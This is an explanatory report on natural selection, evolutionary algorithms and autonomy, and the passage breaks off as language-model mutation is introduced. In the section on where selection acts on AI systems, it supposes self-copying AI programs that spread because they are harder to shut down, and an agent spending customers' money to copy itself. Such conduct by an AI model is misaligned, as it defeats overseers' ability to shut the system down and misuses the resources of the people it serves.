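# Does evolution favour autonomous agents? Natural selection, evolutionary algorithms and machine learning

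## What selection, candidate solutions and autonomy mean

In evolution by natural selection, traits spread through a population or disappear from it because the individuals that carry them survive and reproduce at different rates from those that don't. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed the idea in 1858 to explain how living things change and come to suit their surroundings. Computer scientists later adopted it as a search method, and machine learning researchers now disagree about how closely training an AI system resembles it.

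Whether evolution favours autonomous agents, roughly things that act and keep going on their own account, depends on which senses of "evolution" and "autonomy" are meant. Wolves evolve as some starve and others breed, and dairy cows evolve as farmers choose the bulls. In a looser sense, antenna designs also evolve when a program scores and recombines them. A guide dog and a bacterium are each autonomous in a way the other is not.

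Selection, the broadest of these terms, is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of how they perform. In natural selection, the variants' own survival and reproduction determine which ones leave copies, without anyone choosing.

### The conditions for natural selection

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

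1. Individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also do so (heredity).

Later versions mostly require the trait itself to be heritable, not fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage.

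The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave more pups, which also have long legs. If any one of these conditions is missing, the process stops. If all wolves had legs of the same length, hunger would still kill some of them, but there would be no variation in leg length to select from. If leg length depended only on how much a pup had to eat, long-legged wolves would still raise more pups, but those pups' legs would be no longer than other pups' legs. And if the prey were so slow that every wolf ate well, long and short legs would pass to the next generation at the same rate, and only chance would change the mix.

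A struggle over scarce food is not on the list. Lewontin points out that two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith has the arithmetic for a case of this kind. Suppose every cell splits into exactly two, type A after one day and type B after two. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

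where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is about 1.41. Starting from one cell of each, ten days produce 1,024 cells of type A and 32 of type B, although every cell of either type has exactly two offspring. Speed of copying is enough.

The three principles make no reference to genes, or even to life. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added an RNA template. Copying errors produced mutants, and the faster-copying mutants took over. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the environment.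 By contrast, on the view of life's origin that Lewontin reports, the first complex molecules on Earth formed by ordinary chemistry, with no molecule serving as the template for another. However much these molecules varied, there would be no natural selection among them.

The conditions are a good guide to evolution by natural selection but a slightly inexact definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions in both directions, including populations that meet the conditions but settle at a stable mix of types. Godfrey-Smith also considers culling, where disease kills one type faster than another and nothing reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he concludes, after some hesitation, that culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection.

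### Breeders, algorithms and two meanings of fitness

In artificial selection, people decide which individuals breed, but variation and heredity work as they do in the wild. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, note that people have bred plants and animals this way for about twice as long as they have had the wheel, and for most of that time did not know how traits pass from parent to offspring.

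Biologists can often ignore the difference between natural and artificial selection. Godfrey-Smith says it has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice also play a causal part in many "natural" cases. The difference matters much more for autonomy, because a breeder who supplies food and arranges matings can sustain a line of animals that would die out within weeks if left alone.

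An evolutionary algorithm is a software search method similar to natural selection. It repeatedly scores, selects, copies and varies a population of candidate solutions, which are possible answers to a problem. A candidate might be a string of bits, a program, or the set of numbers that determines how a neural network behaves.

Biologists and programmers mean different things by the "fitness" of such individuals. In biology, fitness is expected reproductive success, and Eiben and Smith describe it as something an observer infers afterwards from which individuals survived and bred. In an evolutionary algorithm, it is a score that the programmer defines in advance and that determines which individuals breed. A population of programs can therefore have high "fitness" for escaping a maze but be unable to reproduce outside the computer that runs the search.

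Lichocki, Keller and Floreano (2012), in *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection*, warned biologists who use such simulations not to confuse the score with biological fitness. The two are equal only if the algorithm hands out copies in proportion to the score. Suppose three candidates score 10, 9 and 1. Under a proportional rule, they can expect 50%, 45% and 5% of the copies. If the algorithm copies only the best, the candidate that scored 9 gets no copies, so its biological fitness is zero.

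The choice of selection rule can change what evolves. Lichocki and colleagues simulated 500 teams of two agents over 1,000 generations. Each agent had one performance point, which it could keep or give to its teammate, and the algorithm copied only the agents above a cut-off. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times at each of a hundred cut-off settings. The extent to which teams evolved a division of labour, where one agent gave up its point and the other kept its own, depended on the setting, even though the points worked the same way throughout. To predict what a process will produce, one therefore has to know how strongly it selects as well as what it rewards.

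Some systems combine selection by a breeder with selection by the environment. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes evolution among physical machines with real birth and death, where selection may depend on the environment alone or also on a task score that the user sets.

### Three senses of autonomy

In their review *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no accepted definition of "autonomy" in artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry. Most uses of the term concern self-governance but otherwise fall into two groups.

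Some researchers define autonomy by behaviour. Some engineers call even a remotely controlled Mars rover autonomous, while others require a machine to work without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Froese and colleagues complain that so many artificial systems meet these definitions that the word risks becoming meaningless. Other researchers look at how a system is put together, and reserve the word for systems that produce and sustain themselves, as a living cell does by making its own parts. They call this constitutive autonomy. No robot of their day met that standard, however well it behaved, and the strictest advocates allow no halfway cases.

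For questions about selection it is more useful to keep upkeep and reproduction apart, since a thing can manage one without the other. That gives three senses:

- Behavioural autonomy: choosing actions in response to circumstances without step-by-step instruction.
- Self-maintenance: obtaining what one needs to keep running without help from others. This asks less than constitutive autonomy, and it comes in degrees.
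- Reproductive autonomy: making copies of oneself without another party's decision or machinery.

Moral philosophers also use "autonomy" in another sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that are one's own. The rest of this report does not use the word in that sense.

| | Behavioural autonomy | Self-maintenance | Reproductive autonomy |
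|---|---|---|---|
| Wild wolf | High | Yes | Yes, with a mate |
| Guide dog | High | Partial: people feed and house it | No: a breeding programme picks the parents |
| Virus | Next to none | None | No: the host cell supplies the machinery |
| Thermostat | Minimal | None: it needs power and repairs | None: a factory makes the copies |

A guide dog will refuse an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Its breeders selected for the judgement this takes, but they also chose which dogs mated. So selection can make an animal more autonomous in how it acts while it has little autonomy over its own breeding.

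Natural selection does not require autonomous individuals, and viruses and RNA suggest that it does not always produce them either. A virus does not forage, repair itself or make decisions, and it cannot copy itself without a cell. Yet viruses vary, pass on their variations and spread at different rates, and they evolve quickly. Nobody chooses which viruses get copied, so this is natural selection in the full sense. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes was even less autonomous, since the experimenters supplied both the enzyme and the raw material for copying it.

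A thermostat is at the bottom of the behavioural scale. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off without being told to, and Froese and colleagues quote one writer who counts it as an autonomous agent for that reason. If a model sells well, the factory makes more of them. This is also selection, by customers, but it doesn't enable a thermostat to keep itself running or reproduce.

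### Choosing among candidates and steering one course

Behavioural autonomy means steering, and a thing that steers is easily confused with the process that produced it. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring any optimising process by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that this measure lumps together two very different kinds of process.

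A selection process, in Demski's sense, can try any option and get feedback on each. Trying one option does not change the value of another, and only the final choice counts. A standard example is a program that tests one set of neural-network weights after another and outputs the best it finds. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, senses where the heat is and adjusts its fins, and every adjustment changes what it can still reach. It cannot try ten routes and then choose the best. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the missile with the device one would want for finding its target by selection, which could teleport to any point in space and back.

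The difference between a selection process and a controller affects what one can measure. One can compare the result of selection with a random draw from the same options. A controller's alternatives are paths it never took, so someone has to decide which of them to count.

Selection and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller, since every move it makes in the game counts, but it picks its moves by searching through many possible ones. Selection can also produce a controller. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes experiments in which each robot's genome sets the connections in its neural network. The first genomes are random, and so is the robots' driving. Experimenters score the robots on measures such as how fast and straight they move and how often they collide, then copy from the better ones.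 Eiben and Smith report that a few hundred generations of this kind of selection gave efficient behaviour in a wide range of experiments. The result is a controller that steers a robot around obstacles, though the process of scoring and copying does no steering itself.

The same kind of loop can produce objects with no behaviour. Eiben and Smith also describe an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm designed for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The algorithm generated and tested thousands of designs. An antenna has no sensors and makes no decisions, and stronger selection for a better antenna would not have changed that. Whether selection produces behavioural autonomy depends on whether the candidates can act and, if they can, whether acting well improves their score.

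Demski does not claim a clean boundary. He sees a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program as increasingly agent-like, and suspects that something like agency appears well before explicit search does. Biological evolution fits his scheme awkwardly. He calls it selection, but its trials are real lives, and it has no final output for which the earlier trials were only practice. He ends by saying he is still somewhat confused. The distinction is more useful as two questions to ask about any system than as a way to sort systems into two categories.

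Demski also counts training neural networks as selection, although the usual method, gradient descent, keeps no population. It works out which small change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the model's error, and makes all these changes together. It repeats this step many times on the same model, so each version replaces the last.

### Where selection could act on AI systems

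With AI systems there are three levels at which selection might act, and the variants are different things at each.

Within one training run, the variants are behaviours. A model produces many responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent and the low-scoring kinds rarer. The model does not reproduce, and it does not control how its responses are scored.

Developers and customers select among whole models. A company trains several versions, releases one, builds the next on whichever did well and retires the rest, while customers decide which models to pay for. This resembles breeding guide dogs, where breeders wanted dogs with judgement. If buyers want systems that work unsupervised, this selection can produce a great deal of behavioural autonomy without requiring any reproductive autonomy.

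The third level is running copies that reproduce. If a program can start copies of itself on other machines, and those copies differ in ways they pass on, the ones that multiply faster or are harder to shut down become more common whether or not anybody wants them. The bacterial arithmetic would apply directly. This would be natural selection without a breeder, though it is disputed whether any actual population of AI systems meets Lewontin's conditions.

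Selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin's example is a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus*, carried by particles inside the cell. The mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a mould with only mutant particles dies, so both kinds persist. Researchers can set up the same conflict on purpose. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes experiments in which self-copying programs lived in 400 groups of up to 25. Inside a group, a program that copied itself replaced a neighbour, and some tasks sped up copying more than others. Between groups, regular tournaments rewarded the group whose members performed the widest range of tasks. The experimenters could switch either pressure on or off. An AI agent that spent its customers' money on starting more copies of itself would face a similar conflict, because it would have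 more copies running but would lose out when the customers chose their next model.

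## How an evolutionary algorithm searches a population

The same short loop of scoring, copying and varying produced both NASA's evolved antenna and the robots that steer around obstacles. The solutions it can find depend on how the programmer defines each step.

The first choice is the encoding, the form in which the program stores, copies and alters a candidate. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes how John Long and his team built swimming robots modelled on tadpoles to test an idea about why early fish evolved vertebrae. Each robot's genome held two numbers, which set the length and bending stiffness of its tail. The researchers scored three robots at a time on how quickly and steadily they swam to a light and circled it, then made the next generation's tails by hand out of gelatine. After ten generations they had evidence that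 stiffer tails gave more thrust. They could not have found out whether a second fin would help, because the encoding had no way to represent one.

Once the encoding is fixed, a typical program runs like this:

```
population ← N random candidates                     (initialise)
score every candidate                                (score)
repeat
    parents    ← N draws that favour high scores     (select)
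    children   ← mix the parents in pairs            (recombine)
    children   ← alter each child a little           (mutate)
    score every child
    population ← the children, or the best of
                 the parents and children together   (replace)
until a score is high enough or time runs out        (stop)
return the best candidate found
```

Recombination, or crossover, builds a child from parts of two parents. In uniform crossover, each bit comes from either parent with equal probability. Mutation makes random changes, such as flipping each bit with a small probability. Some programs replace the whole population in every round. Others make one child at a time, which replaces one of the worst members if it scores at least as well. These programs are "elitist", meaning they never replace their best candidate with a worse one. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based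 Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) analyses one such program. There is usually no way to check whether a better candidate exists, so the programmer sets a target score or a time limit for stopping.

### One generation worked by hand

Suppose the candidates are strings of five bits and the score is the number of ones. Researchers call this problem OneMax. Anyone can see that the answer is 11111, so it is a convenient place to watch the search at work. Take a population of four:

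| String | Score | Expected copies | Average score of a copy after mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00100 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 01001 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 11010 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10111 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The scores add up to 10. If the program draws four parents with probability proportional to score, each draw picks the best string 40% of the time and the worst 10%. The mean score is 2.5 before selection, and the expected mean score of the parents is 3.0.

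We can ignore recombination for now and assume that mutation flips each bit with probability 0.1. On average, a string with s ones keeps nine-tenths of them, and a tenth of its 5 − s zeros become ones. Its expected score is therefore 0.9s + 0.1(5 − s), or 0.5 + 0.8s. Poor strings gain a little on average, while good strings lose because they have more ones to lose. The expected mean score falls from 3.0 to 2.9.

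The geneticist George Price found a general way to separate the two steps. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from a comparison of two populations. Let qᵢ be the share of the first population that belongs to type i, zᵢ the quantity of interest (here the score), and wᵢ the type's fitness in the biologist's sense (here its expected copies). With w̄ as the average fitness, type i accounts for a share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next population. Write zᵢ′ for the average score among its descendants. The change in the mean is then

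Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ splits this into

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

and putting in the definition of qᵢ′ gives the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when candidates with more of the quantity leave more copies. The other part, the transmission term, is the average difference between parents and their descendants, weighted by the number of descendants each parent has.

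In the example, w̄ is 1 because four strings leave four copies. The average of w times z is (0.4 + 1.6 + 3.6 + 6.4)/4 = 3.0. Subtracting the mean score of 2.5 gives a selection term of 0.5. Mutation changes the four scores by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 on average. The mean of these changes, weighted by the number of copies, is (0.12 + 0.08 − 0.12 − 0.48)/4 = −0.1. The mean score therefore rises by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, to 2.9.

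Mean fitness does not always rise. If all four strings were already 11111, the selection term would be zero because their scores would not differ, and mutation would lower the expected mean to 4.5. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the equation to show that mean fitness is certain to increase only when mutation is very rare. Without mutation, proportional copying raises mean fitness by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, which here is 1.25/2.5 = 0.5. This result is a version of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection.

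Longer strings need lower mutation rates. At a rate of 0.1 per bit, a string of 100 bits with 90 ones loses nine ones and gains one on average. At a rate of 0.01, it loses 0.9 and gains 0.1 on average, and many of its copies are unchanged. A common default for a string of n bits is 1/n, which flips an average of one bit per copy.

*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes tracking both terms of the equation during a run to see how much of the progress comes from selection and how much from crossover and mutation. The equation is less useful for forecasting, because predicting the generation after next also requires knowing which strings the next one contains, which the averages don't show. Critics, among them the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have called the equation a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity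 (he thinks he was the first to call it a tautology) and defends it as a way of seeing what selection contributes.

### Choosing the parents

Copying in proportion to score is also called roulette-wheel selection, since each candidate gets a slice of the wheel as wide as its score. In tournament selection, the program picks a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. Truncation selection discards everything below a cut-off and copies the rest equally. On the four strings, the chance that a given draw picks each one is:

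| Score of the string | Proportional | Tournament of two | Truncation to the best half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.25% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18.75% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 31.25% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 43.75% | 50% |
| Expected mean of the parents | 3.0 | 3.125 | 3.5 |

Adding 100 to every score leaves the strings in the same order and the same distance apart, but under proportional selection the best then has a 25.4% chance of being the parent and the worst 24.6%. The expected gain in the mean falls from 0.5 to about 0.012. Tournaments and truncation use only the order of the scores, so their columns stay the same.

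A similar effect slows proportional selection near the end of a run, when the surviving candidates all have almost equal scores. One measure of this is the takeover time, which Günter Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds of selection alone before a single copy of the best candidate multiplies to fill the population. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* calculates it for several methods. For tournaments of size s in a population of n, it is about (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s generations. With 256 candidates, that is between ten and eleven generations for tournaments of two and fewer than three for tournaments of sixteen. Proportional selection among 256 candidates with evenly spaced scores takes roughly n ln n generations, or about 1,400.

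Truncation is the easiest case to work out. If the best half survives and each survivor leaves two copies, the best candidate's copies double every generation and fill a population of 256 in eight generations. For a program that keeps the best μ of λ candidates, the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give the number of generations as ln λ/ln(λ/μ).

Goldberg and Deb's takeover time measures how fast a population fills up with copies of the best candidate it already has, without mutation or recombination. A short takeover time can be a disadvantage in a real search, because that candidate is rarely the solution and any string the program discards may contain part of it.

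### Losing variety

*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes a direct measure of lost diversity, the proportion of candidates that leave no copies. Truncation selection that keeps only the best half loses at least 50% of candidates. Roulette-wheel selection also loses many, even when all candidates have the same score. In that case, each of N candidates has probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of never being picked in N draws, which is about 37% when N is large.

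Chance losses of this kind add up. To isolate them, Gulayeva and colleagues gave every string the same score and ran selection without mutation or crossover. With 100-bit strings and roulette-wheel selection, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after averages of about 205, 394 and 818 generations. Biologists call this random change drift, and it works faster in small populations. Much of it comes from how the program spins the wheel. When the researchers used a variant that spins the wheel once and picks all the parents at evenly spaced points around it, each string was copied exactly once per generation, and the population was as varied after 100,000 generations as at the start.

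The best candidate can also disappear by chance. In the four-string example, the probability that none of the four draws picks 10111 is 13% (0.6⁴), which is a good reason to use elitism.

A population converges prematurely when it becomes uniform before finding a good answer. Strong selection and luck both contribute. Goldberg and Deb explain that a string can become common because a few of its bits matter a great deal, and the values of its other bits spread with them. By the time those other bits begin to affect the ranking, their better values may have disappeared, and only mutation can restore them. They examine the problem in Genitor, a program that always deletes the worst member of the population. Early in a run, its best candidates multiply by a factor of between 2.7 and 7.4 per generation, compared with at most two under selection by tournaments of two. They suspect this rapid growth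 led Genitor's designer to use very large populations and several populations side by side.

The remedies they list include weaker selection at the start, a higher mutation rate where the search has stalled, and "niching", in which different kinds of candidate occupy separate parts of the population. All of them slow the search on easy problems.

### How long the search takes

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, the simplest in the family, has a population of one string of n bits. It copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores no worse.

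On OneMax, the algorithm's expected running time is of order n log n. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, explains the logarithm by comparison with a collector who receives one random coupon a day and wants all n colours. Early on, nearly every coupon is new. Once the collector has half the colours, one coupon in two is new on average, and at 90% it is one in ten. The full set takes at most n(1 + ln n) days on average, and the last few colours take up much of that time.

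If a string of n bits has i zeros left to flip, the chance that mutation flips one particular zero and nothing else is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Flipping any of the i zeros is an improvement, so an improvement takes at most en/i attempts on average. Adding this up from i = n down to i = 1 gives roughly en ln n. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) gives a bound of en(1 + ln(n/2)) for a random starting string, and *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, en ln n − 1.89n plus small terms. For 100 bits, that formula gives about 1,070 attempts, compared with about 10³⁰ for guessing whole strings at random.

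This depends on every correct bit raising the score. In a problem called Jump, the score rises with the number of ones only until k zeros are left. Strings with fewer than k zeros score very badly, except for the string with none, which scores highest. With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100, one with 97 scores 3, and one with all 100 scores 104.

A program that uses only mutation soon reaches 96 ones and gets stuck. It then has to flip the four remaining zeros in one copy and leave the other 96 bits alone, which has probability (1/100)⁴ × 0.99⁹⁶, or about one in 260 million. For a string of n bits and a gap of k bits, the wait is of order nᵏ, so each extra bit in the gap multiplies it by about n. OneMax has the same optimum, but the last four bits take fewer than 600 attempts on average, because each corrected bit raises the fitness and the program can fix them one at a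 time.

### What recombination adds

Crossover is a second way to get across such gaps. The two best strings of the earlier example, 11010 and 10111, both have ones in the first and fourth positions and differ at the other three. Uniform crossover makes 11111 if it picks the parent with the one at each of those three positions, which has a one in eight chance. Mutating 10111 without crossover, at 0.1 per bit, gives 11111 about one time in fifteen. The children of crossover average 3.5 ones, the same as their parents, so on OneMax crossover adds nothing to the Price equation's transmission term, but it gives selection a wider spread of children to work on.

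John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan, gave a more ambitious account of crossover in 1975. He studied patterns that many strings share, such as "ones in the second and third positions". A pattern spreads if the strings that carry it score above average and crossover and mutation do not break it up too often. Goldberg and Deb write its growth per generation as φ(1 − ε), where φ is the growth from selection and ε is the chance of disruption. Crossover is less likely to split short patterns. According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work by spreading short, good patterns and then joining them into longer ones.

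The growth formula is sound, but it does not prove that the joining usually happens or that it explains why the algorithms succeed. In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed problems to suit the hypothesis and favour crossover. They divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks and rewarded each block only when it was complete. Forrest and Mitchell then found that a simple program that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, solved such a problem about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population, spreading its useless bits and wiping out the partial progress other strings had made on other blocks. Goldberg and Deb had described this fault.

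The firmest evidence for crossover comes from the Jump benchmark and does not rely on short patterns. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) explain the mechanism in *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jumpₖ*. If two parents each have k zeros, all in different places, they differ at 2k positions. Uniform crossover picks the 1 at all of these positions with probability (1/2)²ᵏ, or 4⁻ᵏ, whatever the length of the string. For k = 4, the chance of producing a string of all ones is one in 256, if mutation then leaves the child unchanged.

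This works only if the population contains such parents. If the population consists of copies of one string, crossover produces that string again. In 2002, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener published the first proof that crossover speeds up the search on Jump, but their proof applied only when crossover was extremely rare, so that mutation had time to spread the zeros around. For the standard algorithm with crossover at ordinary rates, later proofs showed only that the time falls from nᵏ to about nᵏ⁻¹, although experiments suggested that the algorithm was far faster. Opris and colleagues closed much of this gap between proof and experiment for a slightly altered algorithm, in which each pair of parents has several children and only the best competes for a place in the population. They proved that its population becomes almost as diverse as possible.

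Most of this work treated crossover as reducing diversity, which mutation then had to restore. Opris and Antipov found that crossover can instead help maintain diversity if the program often picks the two most dissimilar strings as parents. Mutation occasionally produces a pair further apart than any before. Crossover between them then makes more pairs at the same distance, so the population keeps that distance even if it loses any one string. Their algorithm solves Jump in time of order k4ᵏ n log n. Crossover can even help a little on OneMax, which has no gap to jump. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ, λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) proves that one crossover-based algorithm solves it in less than order n log n time.

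### No free lunch

These results are all for particular problems. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, if only the first visit to each candidate is counted.

Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, giving eight possible arrangements. One method opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the right box and uses what it finds to choose the next. Either method finds a 1 within two boxes in six of the eight arrangements, because over all the arrangements, the contents of the opened boxes carry no information about the closed ones. The same is true of larger sets, so a program that deliberately keeps the worst candidate does as well, averaged over all arrangements, as one that keeps the best.

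The theorem allows some methods to do better than others on the problems people have. In nearly all of the arrangements it averages over, scores are scattered over the candidates without any pattern, and a small change to a good candidate is no more likely to give another good one than a blind guess is. Antennas and robot controllers are different, since a slightly bent antenna usually performs much like the original. On OneMax, the (1+1) algorithm beats random guessing by 27 orders of magnitude at 100 bits, which is consistent with the theorem because OneMax is a single problem. The theorem does rule out the claim that evolutionary search is good whatever the problem, so its success has to come from a match between the changes the program makes and the way scores are arranged.

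### Four families of algorithm

That match depends largely on the encoding, and the main families of evolutionary algorithm developed around different encodings. Genetic algorithms, in Holland's tradition, typically vary strings of symbols and rely heavily on crossover.

Evolution strategies vary lists of real numbers, such as lengths and angles. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them in Berlin in the 1960s, at first with physical experiments. In one, they changed the angles of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel at random and kept the changes that reduced drag. Mutation adds a small random amount to every number. As it runs, the program increases the typical size of these changes if many mutants succeed, because the changes are probably too small, and reduces it if hardly any do.

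The best-known modern version, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), also learns the direction of useful steps. It draws each generation as a bell-shaped cloud of points, moves the centre of the cloud towards the best of them, and stretches the cloud along directions that have led to better scores. If two numbers must rise together for the score to improve, the cloud becomes a long diagonal ellipse, and most mutants then change both at once. Some other evolution strategies use the scores of their random samples to estimate a gradient.

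Genetic programming varies computer programs. John Koza, its best-known pioneer, wrote programs as trees. In the tree for (x + 3) × y, the multiplication is at the top, with y on one branch and the addition on the other. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, so the child is still a valid program, though often a useless one. Some recent systems have a language model write the changes instead.

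Neuroevolution evolves neural networks. It can change only the connection strengths, or weights, as in the robots that evolved to avoid obstacles, or it can change the wiring too. A widely used method called NEAT starts with very small networks and lets mutation add neurons and connections. All four families use the same loop, and they overlap a good deal, since a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy can evolve a network's weights.

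### When the score points the wrong way

No encoding helps much if the score leads the search away from the best answer. Researchers call such problems deceptive, and a string of three bits is enough to create one. In one example, 000 scores 8, any string with a single 1 scores 4, any string with two 1s scores 0, and 111 scores 10. Strings that begin with 0 average 4 and strings that begin with 1 average 3.5, and the same holds for the other two positions. A program that judges bits one at a time will therefore settle on 000, which it can improve on only by flipping all three bits at once. Goldberg and Deb argue that a genetic algorithm can still succeed by treating the three bits as a unit, so long as whoever chose the encoding placed them close enough together on the string that crossover seldom separates them.

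Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried removing the goal from the score when they used NEAT to evolve controllers for simulated robots in a maze. In the harder of their mazes, scoring robots by how close they finish to the exit rewards them for driving into dead ends that are near it in a straight line, while the actual route starts by leading away from it. Their alternative, novelty search, scores a robot by how far it finishes from the nearest final positions of other robots in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. A robot that stops in a dead end scores well if it is the first to get there, but once many have stopped there, a robot has to finish somewhere else to score well.

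On the hard maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit did so in 3 of 40. Both methods reliably solved an easier maze, but novelty search was faster.

The experimenters helped novelty search when they chose to measure novelty by where a robot finished. A closed maze has a limited number of places to finish, and the exit is one of them. If they had measured how often each robot turned left, the search could have kept finding new behaviours without ever approaching the exit. Lehman and Stanley also tested a maze with an opening in its outer wall that let robots wander off indefinitely, and novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage.

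MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, brings back the ordinary score but limits which candidates compete. The programmer picks a few features of behaviour or design and divides their possible values into a grid. The program repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, mutates the candidate in it, scores the result and finds the cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the program stores the new one there. If speed is one of the features, a slow, stable walking robot does not compete with a fast, unstable one. At the end, the programmer has the best candidate found for each filled cell, rather than a single best candidate overall.

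Mouret, Clune and their colleagues used the method to build a collection of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. When they damaged a leg, the robot tested a few gaits from the collection and usually took less than two minutes to find one that worked. Keeping many kinds of candidate also helps against deception, because the ancestors of a good design may come from quite different cells and score too low to survive in a single population.

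### What the search needs

An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to rank the candidates. This can be a formula, a physical test such as Long's water tank, or a comparison with everything seen so far, as in novelty search. Without a ranking, the loop still runs, but the population drifts until every string is the same, as Gulayeva and colleagues' flat-score experiment shows. The score has to make some candidates more likely to be copied than others, but it need not measure what the programmer had in mind.

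Like natural selection, the search also needs variation and heredity. If mutation flipped each bit of the four example strings with probability 0.5, every child would be a random string with an expected score of 2.5. Selection would still raise the parents' mean score by 0.5 to 3.0, but the transmission term would be −0.5, cancelling the gain.

Finally, the search needs a path of small changes from the starting population to a good answer, with each step doing well enough to survive. This is the hardest condition to check in advance. OneMax has such a path, but in Jump the path stops short of the best answer. Crossover, novelty search and MAP-Elites are ways to cross such a gap, either by combining partial solutions or by keeping candidates that selection on score alone would discard.

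None of these conditions requires a candidate to be an agent. The string 10111 evolves without sensing anything, choosing anything or keeping itself going. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* contrasts the central loop of mainstream evolutionary computing with populations of robots that would "decide" when to mate and with whom. In the central loop, the program does all the copying and deleting, whether the candidate is a robot's controller or the shape of an antenna.

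## Evolutionary search with language models

Random mutation works tolerably on bit strings because every string is a valid candidate. It works much less well on computer code. The Python line `total = price * count` has 21 characters, and each can be replaced by any of 94 other printable keyboard characters, so there are 1,974 ways to change a single character. Nearly all of them misspell a name or break the syntax, and the program crashes. Changing the asterisk to a plus sign is one of the few that leave it running, but it then gives the wrong total. Koza's tree encoding prevents only the syntax errors.

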